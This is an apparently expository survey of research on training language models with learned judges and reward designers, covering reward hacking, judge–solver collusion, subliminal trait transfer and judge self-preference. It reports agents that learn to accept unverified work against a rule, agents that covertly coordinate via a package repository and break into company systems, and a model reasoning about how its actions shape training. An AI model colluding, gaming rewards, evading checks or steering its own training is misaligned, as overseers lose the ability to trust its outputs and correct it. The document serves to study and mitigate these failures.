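The team's final model scored 67.3 on the development tasks and 48.2 on the hidden ones, compared with 66.5 and 47.9 for the official instruction-tuned version. The base model had scored 15.9 and 9.2. The gain carried over to the hidden tasks, so the agents had not merely tuned their model to the questions they could see. Because a single evaluation can overstate a model's performance, they re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

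The averages hide uneven performance across tasks. Under the settings used during the campaign, the team's model scored far below the official one on logic puzzles and below it on mathematics, but made up for this on a text game that requires several actions in a row. Without the game, it trailed the official model by about four points on both sets of tasks. When an outer score averages six abilities, a designer can raise it by improving one ability at the expense of another, whether or not users would accept that trade.

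Athanor also gives an example of a designer repairing its subordinate's objective. One agent noticed that its model often repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word, as the evaluation required on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning had not fixed this because the model picked its words partly at random in training, so it rarely looped and was rarely penalized for looping. The agent then had the model generate a quarter of its training answers by always choosing the most likely next word, and gave looping answers a reward of zero. The number of loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and the model's development score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents adopted the method within hours. The first agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time, so the change in sampling may not account for all of the improvement.

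## Training designer and subordinate together

The designer in DoorKey changes the reward only after a training run finishes. In joint training, the designer and subordinate learn at the same time, and each one's score depends on what the other does. This saves computation and keeps the objective matched to the subordinate's ability, but the two can also reach high scores together without doing the task.

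### How two learners settle on a wrong answer

Suppose the right answer to a question is 1. A judge starts with the correct standard, $x = 1$, and a subordinate starts with the answer $y = 0$. The subordinate's score is $-(x-y)^2$, so it improves by moving towards the standard, and if the judge never changes, the subordinate ends at 1. But suppose the judge also learns from this score, perhaps because the builders take agreement as a sign that both are right. If the two learn at the same speed, they meet at 0.5. If the judge learns four times as fast, they meet at 0.2. In both cases the score is then at its maximum, so training moves neither learner any further.

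The two have colluded, although they exchanged no messages and neither had any aim beyond its own score. (Agents can also coordinate openly. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation used a package repository as a message board and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.)

A subordinate can exploit a fixed reward only by finding an error already in it. People can find the same error by looking at the subordinate's highest-scoring outputs, and then correct it. In joint training, the learning can create the error, as it did with the judge that started out correct.

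In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat this co-adaptation as a separate cause of reward hacking, alongside optimization pressure and the detail lost when people turn their goals into a score. They argue that a model and its evaluator often come to share blind spots instead of removing them. They offer this as a hypothesis to organize other people's findings, so controlled experiments are better evidence.

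### A proposer, a solver and a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran such experiments with a single language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, that played both roles under different prompts. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The proposer writes a short Python function, an input and its own claim about the output.
2. An executor runs the program.
3. A gate admits the task to the training pool or discards it.
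4. The solver predicts the output of tasks from the pool, with 16 attempts at each.
5. The training algorithm rewards both roles and updates the shared weights.

The strict gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish and give the same output. With the gate off, every proposal that the software can parse enters the pool.

The solver's reward had two versions. The grounded reward was 1 if an answer matched the executor's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward did not use the executor and was instead the fraction of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer.

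The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts, so it is higher for harder tasks. For this reward, an attempt counts as a success if it matches the executor's output (for a grounded proposer) or the proposer's own claimed output (for an ungrounded one). An ungrounded proposer can therefore get the full reward by claiming a wrong output, because correct answers then count as failures.

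### Why agreement can reward a wrong answer

Suppose ten of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one, and the other three each give a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Attempts | Agreement reward | Difference from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 10 | 10/16 = 0.625 | +0.19 |
| Right answer | 3 | 3/16 = 0.19 | −0.25 |
| Other wrong answers | 1 each | 1/16 = 0.06 | −0.38 |

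The average reward is 0.4375. Pu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the group average and makes above-average answers more likely. Here the update makes the common wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. If this continues until all 16 attempts give the wrong answer, each earns 1. Every reward then equals the average, so the solver learns nothing more from the task and stays wrong.

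To detect this, Pu and colleagues subtract the solver's true accuracy from its average agreement reward. In the example, the gap is 0.4375 − 0.1875 = 0.25, and it reaches 1 when all the answers are the same wrong one.

### Seven configurations

Pu and colleagues tried seven combinations of rewards and gate on two tasks. The second task replaced Python with a small language of 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, applied to two integers. Every valid expression in this language outputs exactly one integer. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

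| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

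Every solver improved when the gate was on, even those that never received a reward based on the true output. When it was off, accuracy on Python fell below 1% regardless of the reward.

The collapse had a different cause under each reward. Solvers with the agreement reward settled on shared wrong answers, and their gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Solvers with the grounded reward failed because the pool filled with programs that had no stable output. For example, Python can print the elements of a set in a different order from one run to the next, so a recorded output is not a reliable answer. With the gate on, the gap stayed near zero for an ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward.

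The small language can't express an ambiguous program, so it separates these causes. In that language, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, while those with the agreement reward still got worse. With only 150 test expressions, the standard error is about 0.04, so 0.50 and 0.58 do not differ reliably from 0.53. The drop to 0.18 is far too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions.

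### A grounded proposer and a faster collapse

On Python without a gate, the solver with the agreement reward collapsed in fewer steps when its proposer was grounded, that is, had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily, whether or not they are correct.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that clean tasks speed up agreement. On the small language, the solver with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. A grounded proposer evidently doesn't prevent the collapse of a solver trained on agreement, but it is unclear whether it generally makes the outcome worse.

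### How much the gate can leak

Using the ungrounded proposer and the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues then changed the gate so that a program that failed its check still had probability $\varepsilon$ of being admitted. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 5% raised the gap on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate Python test questions barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 when $\varepsilon$ was 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

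A score averaged over a wider mix of tests hid the collapse. At a leak of 40%, the score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning. Computing the gap requires true answers for only a sample of those tasks, and the reward need not use them.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. The same leak had done almost no damage when it was present from the start. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so either timing or chance could explain the difference between the late leak and the early one.

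A strict gate can also admit too few tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving. Leaks in the gate did not help, so Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

### Is the gate more important than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters more for stability than the reward does. Their results support a narrower claim, because the gate runs every program and so draws on the same outside source as the grounded reward. The stable runs with an agreement reward did not depend on the model's judgment alone, since the executor had already removed every task without a definite answer.

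Without the gate, the grounded reward was not properly grounded on Python, because it compared answers with unstable program outputs. In the small language, where outputs were always stable, the grounded reward prevented a collapse without a gate. But it produced no clear improvement, so the gate may do more than remove ambiguity.

The experiments also used one small model in both roles, and they did not test an ungrounded proposer with a grounded solver and a strict gate. A gate of this kind does not check whether the solver's most common answer is right. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on valid programs, an agreement reward would presumably reinforce that mistake. Where an executor is available, it makes sense to use it for both the gate and the reward.

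### When accepting unchecked work pays

Learners can also come to collude when they are rewarded for being right. Luo and colleagues studied pairs of agents, both running the model Qwen3.6-27B, over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. Logs typically have 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the rule always requires a rejection.

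A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth about the work, whether or not the agent saw the log. If the work is correct with probability $p$, the expected points are

$$\text{accept: } 10p, \qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p).$$

Accepting earns more points on average when $10p > 10 - 10p$, or $p > 1/2$. These agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points on average and following the rule earned 1.3. The incentive to skip the check grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

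No agent broke the rule in the first episode. Whenever agents rejected correct work, the game reported that the verdict was wrong, and the agents wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted work without the log, and overall both agents accepted in 65.0% of episodes. Their weights had not changed, so they learned this only from their notes and earlier feedback.

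Neither agent is strictly a designer, because the verdicts do not train anyone. But a judge that learns from whether its verdicts were right has the same incentive as a designer.

A penalty for accepting bad work is an obvious remedy, but its size has to depend on $p$. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs $1 + \lambda$. Accepting without evidence still pays more unless the extra penalty $\lambda$ is at least

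$$\lambda^* = \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

This is about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$, so a penalty that works at first becomes too small as the subordinate improves.

### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on whether the complete log arrived. A simple text comparison checks this without a language model.

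| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$. But always rejecting is not the agent's best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it.

The method also assigns each reward to the step it depends on. A message receives the average reward of the two verdicts it could affect, and a private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict. Steps in which the agent works on its own task receive +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

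After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, both agents accepted without evidence in 1.0% of episodes on new task sequences of the original length, down from 65.0%. Their success rate on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. With an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

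The reward for the agents' own work matters because the same weights do both jobs. After four updates, agents trained without this reward solved 80.8% of their tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, while agents trained with it solved 86.7% and colluded in 8.3%.

A model that rejected everything would also have had no collusion, so Luo and colleagues tested the agents with enough room to send the logs. The trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work whose complete log had arrived, almost the same as before training. They still accepted correct work without a complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Some of these cases were miscounted because the strict text comparison missed complete logs that arrived in a slightly different format.

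These results come from one environment with one kind of rule, though rewording the rule or changing the message limit made little difference. The method needs evidence that a program can check and that the agents can't forge. It would suit a rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass", but not one where someone has to judge how good the evidence is.

### Rewarding a proposer for useful tasks

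The proposers in *Survive or Collapse* received higher rewards for harder tasks. A hard task isn't necessarily useful, and the solver may learn quite different things from two tasks it completes equally often. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for tasks that should help the solver with a set of reference problems.

The method computes two gradients of the solver's loss, $g$ on the proposed task with a verified solution and $g_{\text{ref}}$ on the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

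$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on the new task also lowers the loss on the reference problems. Tasks qualify only if the solver completes them in some but not all attempts. The estimate covers one small step, so it can have the short-horizon bias described earlier. The alternative is to train a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and measure the improvement. In the paper's version, 20 steps of this took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

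In a test with coding tasks, the references were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Over three runs with each reward, average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with a reward for difficulty. Some of this gain came from extra computation, because the runs with the difficulty reward used only 71 GPU-hours. At 69 GPU-hours each, the gains were about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

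When the proposer could see the reference, it scored well with tasks that could teach the solver very little. In a test on theorem proving, it received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was the solver's proof. The easiest way to match the reference was to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the qualifying proposals were near-copies, many identical except for the names. With the difficulty reward, the rate was below 1% by iteration 40.

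Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought the rate below 0.5%. In a single run of each, the system then proved the same number of theorems as with the difficulty reward in 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150, the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323. A reward for novelty alone did slightly worse than the difficulty reward, so the proposer needed both parts. Keeping the reference out of the proposer's prompt, as in the coding test, removes this shortcut altogether.

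### Judges that go out of date

No program can check the answer in writing or conversation tasks, so a language model usually scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria. A fixed rubric can stop working as the subordinate improves. The subordinate may learn to satisfy the criteria without writing well, develop faults that the rubric doesn't cover, or start getting the same score for every answer.

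*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the scoring system change during training. Every five training steps, a language-model designer examines recent answers and how each part of the system scored them. It can propose changes to the criteria, to how the system turns judgments into points, or to how it combines those points. The old and new versions then score the same answers, and the new version takes over only if it corrects the fault that prompted the change and still scores sound answers properly.

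The main tests used Qwen3-4B as the subordinate. The table shows scores averaged over three outside judges and how often an audit found known patterns of reward hacking.

| | Writing | Role-play | Hacking in writing | Hacking in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Final EvoRS system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | | |

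Training with the fixed rubric made role-play slightly worse. EvoRS started from the same rubric, so the difference between them came from the later changes. The designer did not know the audit's categories, so it couldn't adjust the system just to pass the audit.

The final scoring system worked much less well when a new subordinate trained on it from the beginning. Like an objective tuned with a warm start, it suited a learner that had already trained on the earlier versions. The role-play score was also much lower, at 61.2, when only the criteria changed and the method for turning them into points stayed the same.

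### When every answer gets the same score

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rubric fails to distinguish between answers. One model, Qwen3-8B, alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics on a fixed schedule, while a smaller frozen model applied the rubrics. At most checkpoints up to step 800, all the answers to a prompt got the same score for 27% to 29% of prompts, with a high of 32% at step 200. At step 1,000 the figure was 44%. GRPO learns nothing from these prompts because it relies on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

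Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too crude or that the answers are alike. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, checks whether the answers differ by comparing their wording and meaning. It saves the prompt for training the rubric writer if they do and skips it otherwise. RACE switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups of answers have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

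Across eight benchmarks, the model trained with RACE averaged 73.0. Models trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0, and the best system with a fixed schedule averaged 71.3. Another method that trained both roles together averaged 68.6, so joint training does not always beat a fixed rubric.

RACE has a weakness that could let an error reinforce itself. To train the rubric writer, it takes two answers and orders them by the old rubric's scores. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old difference in score and $m$ the difference under a new rubric, the new rubric earns

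$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\, 0.05)},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric preferred the worse answer by 0.02. A new rubric that prefers it by 0.05 earns 1, and one that prefers the better answer by 0.05 earns −1. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed rule for breaking ties chooses the answer to favour, so the direction says nothing about quality.

The old order was presumably right more often than not, because the rubrics also improved on outside tests. On RewardBench 2, which measures how well a judge picks out better answers, they scored 49.2, compared with 46.0 for the best fixed schedule. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics in place of the small frozen judge, the scores were 65.7 and 63.4. Having people or a program order a few pairs would help catch cases where the old rubric was wrong.

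### One set of weights for two jobs

Sharing weights between the two roles saves memory, but training for one role can worsen performance in the other. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs, using unit tests as the reward. In one version, the same small set of trainable weights was also trained to compare programs and repair faulty ones.

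They measured drift with the KL divergence, which grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. After five rounds, it was 0.0822 with the extra training and 0.0024 without it. The solutions used in training shrank from an average of 185 tokens to 95 with the extra training, but stayed near 180 without it. By the sixth round, the model passed more of its training problems than at any earlier point. Yet on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it solved 77.4% at the first attempt, down from 79.6% before training.

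Unit tests supplied the reward throughout, so the two roles did not collude on a false score. The drop on HumanEval is only a few problems in a single run and could be chance. The drift is much clearer, but the version with extra training also received more updates, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not run a comparison with equal numbers of updates. Most of the extra training was on repairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning to judge. A sensible next test would be to give the two roles separate weights.

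### What to change and what to keep fixed

The case for letting the judge change is strong where a fixed one stops giving useful scores, as in role-play. The case for keeping something fixed follows from the example of the judge and subordinate that met at 0.5. Suppose the judge's score includes a second term for staying close to the truth on questions whose answers people know:

$$-(x-y)^2 - k\,(x-1)^2.$$

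For any positive weight $k$, the two can now settle only at 1, but if $k$ is small, the second term takes effect slowly. With $k = 0.01$ and equal learning speeds, the two first meet near 0.5, then move toward 1 about 400 times more slowly than they approached each other. A short run would therefore end with the two almost equal but at the wrong value.

The better results in these studies all relied on something outside the two learners. Pu and colleagues used the executor, Luo and colleagues used the text comparison, and CompassPlay used its reference problems. EvoRS and RACE changed the criteria but kept fixed the model that applied them. Builders can therefore let the designed objective change while keeping fixed whatever tests each change.

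A fixed model is a weaker anchor than an executor, because the subordinate can learn to exploit the model's errors and may also pick up its traits. It is safer to use a different judge, or several, for the final evaluation. These judges also need occasional updates, which people should make on a separate schedule, using evidence that neither learner produced.

### A model that reasons about its own training

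The forms of collusion above don't require a model to understand how training works, but some models show such understanding. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced in training and become more likely in later models, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this unprompted, in test environments that did not mention training.

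In the examples, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that those goals don't change. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's habit of thinking about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

They did not study a system with a designer and a subordinate. In joint training, a model that reasons this way might also consider how its answers would change the judge, and might steer it on purpose. None of the experiments above tested for that. Højmark and Newman recommend searching the transcripts produced during training, because a check of the finished model can miss reasoning that matters most while the weights are still changing.

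## Traits that pass from a judge to a student through scores

In subliminal learning, a student language model trains on text from another model, the teacher, and picks up a trait that the text does not express. In a typical case, a teacher told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts to name the owl as its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers gives the student a similar shift. Other models represent owls by different vectors, so the effect rarely transfers between different models.

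A judge gives the student much less to learn from, because the student writes all the text itself and receives one number for each answer. If the judge stays fixed, this also rules out the collusion that develops in joint training. The judge could still pass on a preference if that preference consistently led it to score some answers higher than others.

### A judge that only scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's traits pass to a student through scores, using two small models as students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The student writes a list of invented words or a list of numbers such as 4.71. Any list that breaks the format or contains the name of either animal in the test gets the lowest reward in its group.

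The judge is a copy of the student's original model, with a system prompt or fine-tuning that makes it prefer one animal, such as the elephant. It scores each list by the log-probability it assigns to that list, so lists it would be likely to write score well. The student trains on these scores with GRPO for 80 steps, in groups of eight lists per prompt.

Such training shifts a student's preferences among animals for many reasons unrelated to the elephant. Each run therefore has a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, but a judge that prefers a second animal, say the tiger. Let $B$ be the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about preferences. The transfer is half the difference between the twins' changes in $B$:

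$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\big).$$

In one set of runs, the two animals were the sloth and the lemur. Both students' preference for sloths over lemurs fell, but it fell less under the sloth judge (by 0.59) than under the lemur judge (by 0.77), so $S$ was 0.09.

### A small effect in many settings

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for 48 combinations in total. They dropped two because too few of the starting lists were valid, and trained between 8 and 28 pairs of twins for each of the others. They found transfer in 17 combinations at a 5% false-discovery rate, so they expect at most about one in twenty of these findings to be false. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold. The student moved in the judge's direction in all 18, six of which used lists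 of only numbers.

A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between cells, leaves ten cells with an established effect. But 11 of the 28 cells without an established effect had only eight pairs of twins, so an effect there could easily have gone undetected.

$S$ averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, so the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between twins by a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.035} \approx 1.07$. If one student gave the two names equal probability, its twin would give them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

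A shift of this size often doesn't show in the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the twins differed by about one and two percentage points in how often they chose the judge's animal, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for 12 tests.

### Why scores can carry a trait

GRPO standardizes the eight scores in a group by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result $A(c)$ for list $c$. Let $k(c)$ measure how much $B$ rises when training makes list $c$ slightly more likely. It can differ from zero even for a list of numbers, because the same weights produce the numbers and the answers about animals. For a small step of size $\eta$,

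$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_c A(c)\,k(c).$$

The twins start out identical and so have the same $k$ at the first step. The expected difference between them then depends only on where their judges disagree:

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c), \qquad d(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_{\text{elephant}}(c) - A_{\text{tiger}}(c)\big).$$

Since $d$ averages zero within each group, the sum is proportional to the covariance of $d$ and $k$. The same pair of judges can affect one student and not another, as a made-up group of four lists shows.

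| List | $d$ | $k$ for student 1 | $k$ for student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of $d \times k$ | | 0.6 | 0 |

The judges' disagreement pushes student 1 towards elephants. For student 2, the pushes cancel.

### Four stages

Kim and Choi divide the path from the judge's preference to the student's answers into four stages, and the trait can get lost at any of them.

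Emission means that judges score the same lists differently because their prompts contain different animals. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal biased its judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

The judge's number preferences stayed largely the same when the system prompt said "You hate" instead of "You love", and in three of six cells the student still moved towards the hated animal. Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges learned the preference but did not pass it on to their students. The scores may therefore transmit something closer to a word association than to a liking for the animal.

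Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$, measured before training. It predicted transfer only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 across 35 cells. The cell with the highest absorption, 0.42, showed no clear transfer, while a cell with an absorption of 0.03 showed clear transfer.

One reason is that the alignment between $d$ and $k$ changes as the student learns. Transfer, the third stage, is the effect accumulated over all 80 steps, and in some cells the alignment appeared or reversed during those steps.

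In the last stage, behaviour, a change in $B$ affects an answer only if it reaches the form of the name that the student would use. The sloth–lemur runs had about twice the transfer of a set with warblers and slugs, but sampled choices changed only in the warbler–slug set. There the shift had reached "Warbler", the capitalized singular that the student normally uses to begin a direct answer.

### Removing the difference between the judges

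To test the cause, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half their difference, $s$. They then trained on $c + \alpha s$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original reward, and $\alpha = 0$ gives both twins the same reward.

Setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered $S$ from 0.073 to −0.034 in one of the two cells tested and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still learned the format and moved about as far from their starting policy as before. This confirms that the judges' disagreement caused the difference between twins. It is weaker evidence about the four stages, because twins with identical rewards should differ only by chance whatever the mechanism. Doubling the disagreement did not reliably increase the transfer.

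Some obvious safeguards did not help. Transfer still occurred when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks or subtracted the score of an unbiased copy of the model. All runs already included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi then gave each student a judge built on the other student's model. None of the 46 cells showed established transfer. Judges with eight billion parameters also failed to produce it in 16 combinations, even when they came from the student's own model family.

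The new judges still showed their preferences, but on different lists. The pattern of disagreement between two such judges correlated at most 0.12 with the pattern for the student's own model. Each cell had eight pairs of twins, so any single cell is weak evidence. Pooled over all cells, however, same-model judges had a clearly larger effect than judges from the other family.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

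In a version of the experiment with less innocent traits, the judges' prompts expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, while the prompts for the twins' judges expressed a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. There were 12 cells with 40 pairs each, and the students again wrote only invented words or numbers.

At the end of training, transfer was established in six cells, but in two the student moved away from the judge's trait. In one of those two, the judge loved rudeness, but the student became less likely than its twin to call itself rude. The clearest effect in the judge's direction was for harshness in Qwen, at 0.95 standard deviations. That figure measures how consistent the effect was across pairs, not how harsh the student became. On forced-choice questions about its own manner, the answers implied by the student's probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.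 Kim and Choi did not test whether students became ruder or harsher towards users.

One proposal is to screen a judge before training by measuring emission and absorption on a sample of the student's answers. The three cells with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, but two others with absorptions of 0.25 and 0.41 showed none either. Some animal preferences transferred despite an absorption near zero, so a low value doesn't rule out transfer. The screening also works only for traits that someone has thought to name.

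### Preference labels

A judge can pass on a trait without giving numerical scores. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model computed how much more likely each sequence became when its system prompt said it loved cats, for instance. The sequence with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

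The student then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Another student trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. On 50 questions about favourite animals, the first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did in 82% of cases for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, compared with 50% expected by chance.

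Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per comparison. The judge can convey somewhat more because it also selects the pair, and five sequences allow 20 ordered pairs, or about 4.3 bits. A second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect when students imitated the preferred answers, but weakened it under DPO.

Subtracting the unbiased score also isolates the trait, but an ordinary judge would not do this subtraction. When the judge instead compared two answers and picked the one it preferred, as judges usually do, the results were weak and inconsistent. With a judge biased only by its prompt, the corresponding figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the students moved in the wrong direction.

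### Reading a hidden trait out of the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, present a method, SALVE, that looks for such traits without a list of suspects. It searches for the system prompt that would best explain the data:

1. Put a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would be, and tune them until the otherwise frozen model fits the data as well as possible.
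2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words.
3. Build the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

In theory, SALVE should work well on text from a prompted teacher, because no other prompt fits that text better on average than the one that produced it. On number sequences from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method identified it in 7, and seven others never did.

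Hu and colleagues took 740,000 real answer pairs from preference data and selected the 25,000 that agreed most with a hidden prompt, which described either a flatterer or an evil AI. Training on the selected pairs made five models more sycophantic or misaligned, and four of them were unrelated to the model that selected the data. A student can therefore acquire a trait from data selected to favor it, even when the student and the judge come from different model families.

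SALVE recovered a prompt that pointed to the hidden trait in at least one of three runs for almost every student. A second model predicted from each prompt how training had changed the student's behaviour. On randomly selected pairs, these predictions almost never matched the hidden trait, so a suspicious prompt is good evidence of a problem. But some runs on the doctored data produced harmless-looking prompts, including one about a friend recommending a movie, so a harmless-looking prompt is poor evidence that the data are clean.

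Hu and colleagues did not apply SALVE to reinforcement learning, where the student keeps producing new data. One could save the student's answers and scores, turn them into preference pairs and run the search on those, but it may not detect a signal as faint as Kim and Choi's.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

Judges also have a more visible bias, which is to overrate their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Anyone with an independent assessment of the same answers can detect this bias.

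Clear criteria do not remove a judge's bias towards its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, which a computer can check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. That was the most extreme ratio in the study, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. Judges also often favoured models from their own family. On another benchmark, a vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

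Hiding authors' names does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written them. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 8%.

Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment, because a model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognize other wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

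The two biases also affect training differently. If self-preference makes a judge add the same bonus to everything a student writes because the style is familiar, GRPO removes the bonus by subtracting the group average. A hidden trait still affects training because it changes which of the student's answers score higher. Self-preference does more damage when the judge compares different models, for instance when an outer loop uses the judge's scores to decide which student to keep.

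### Choosing a judge

Both biases are reasons to avoid a judge built on the student's own model, and preferably to use one from a different model family. The judge's system prompt should contain only what the task needs, since an unnecessary sentence about a persona can affect the scores. In one of Kim and Choi's experimental conditions, rewording that sentence removed the effect on the student.

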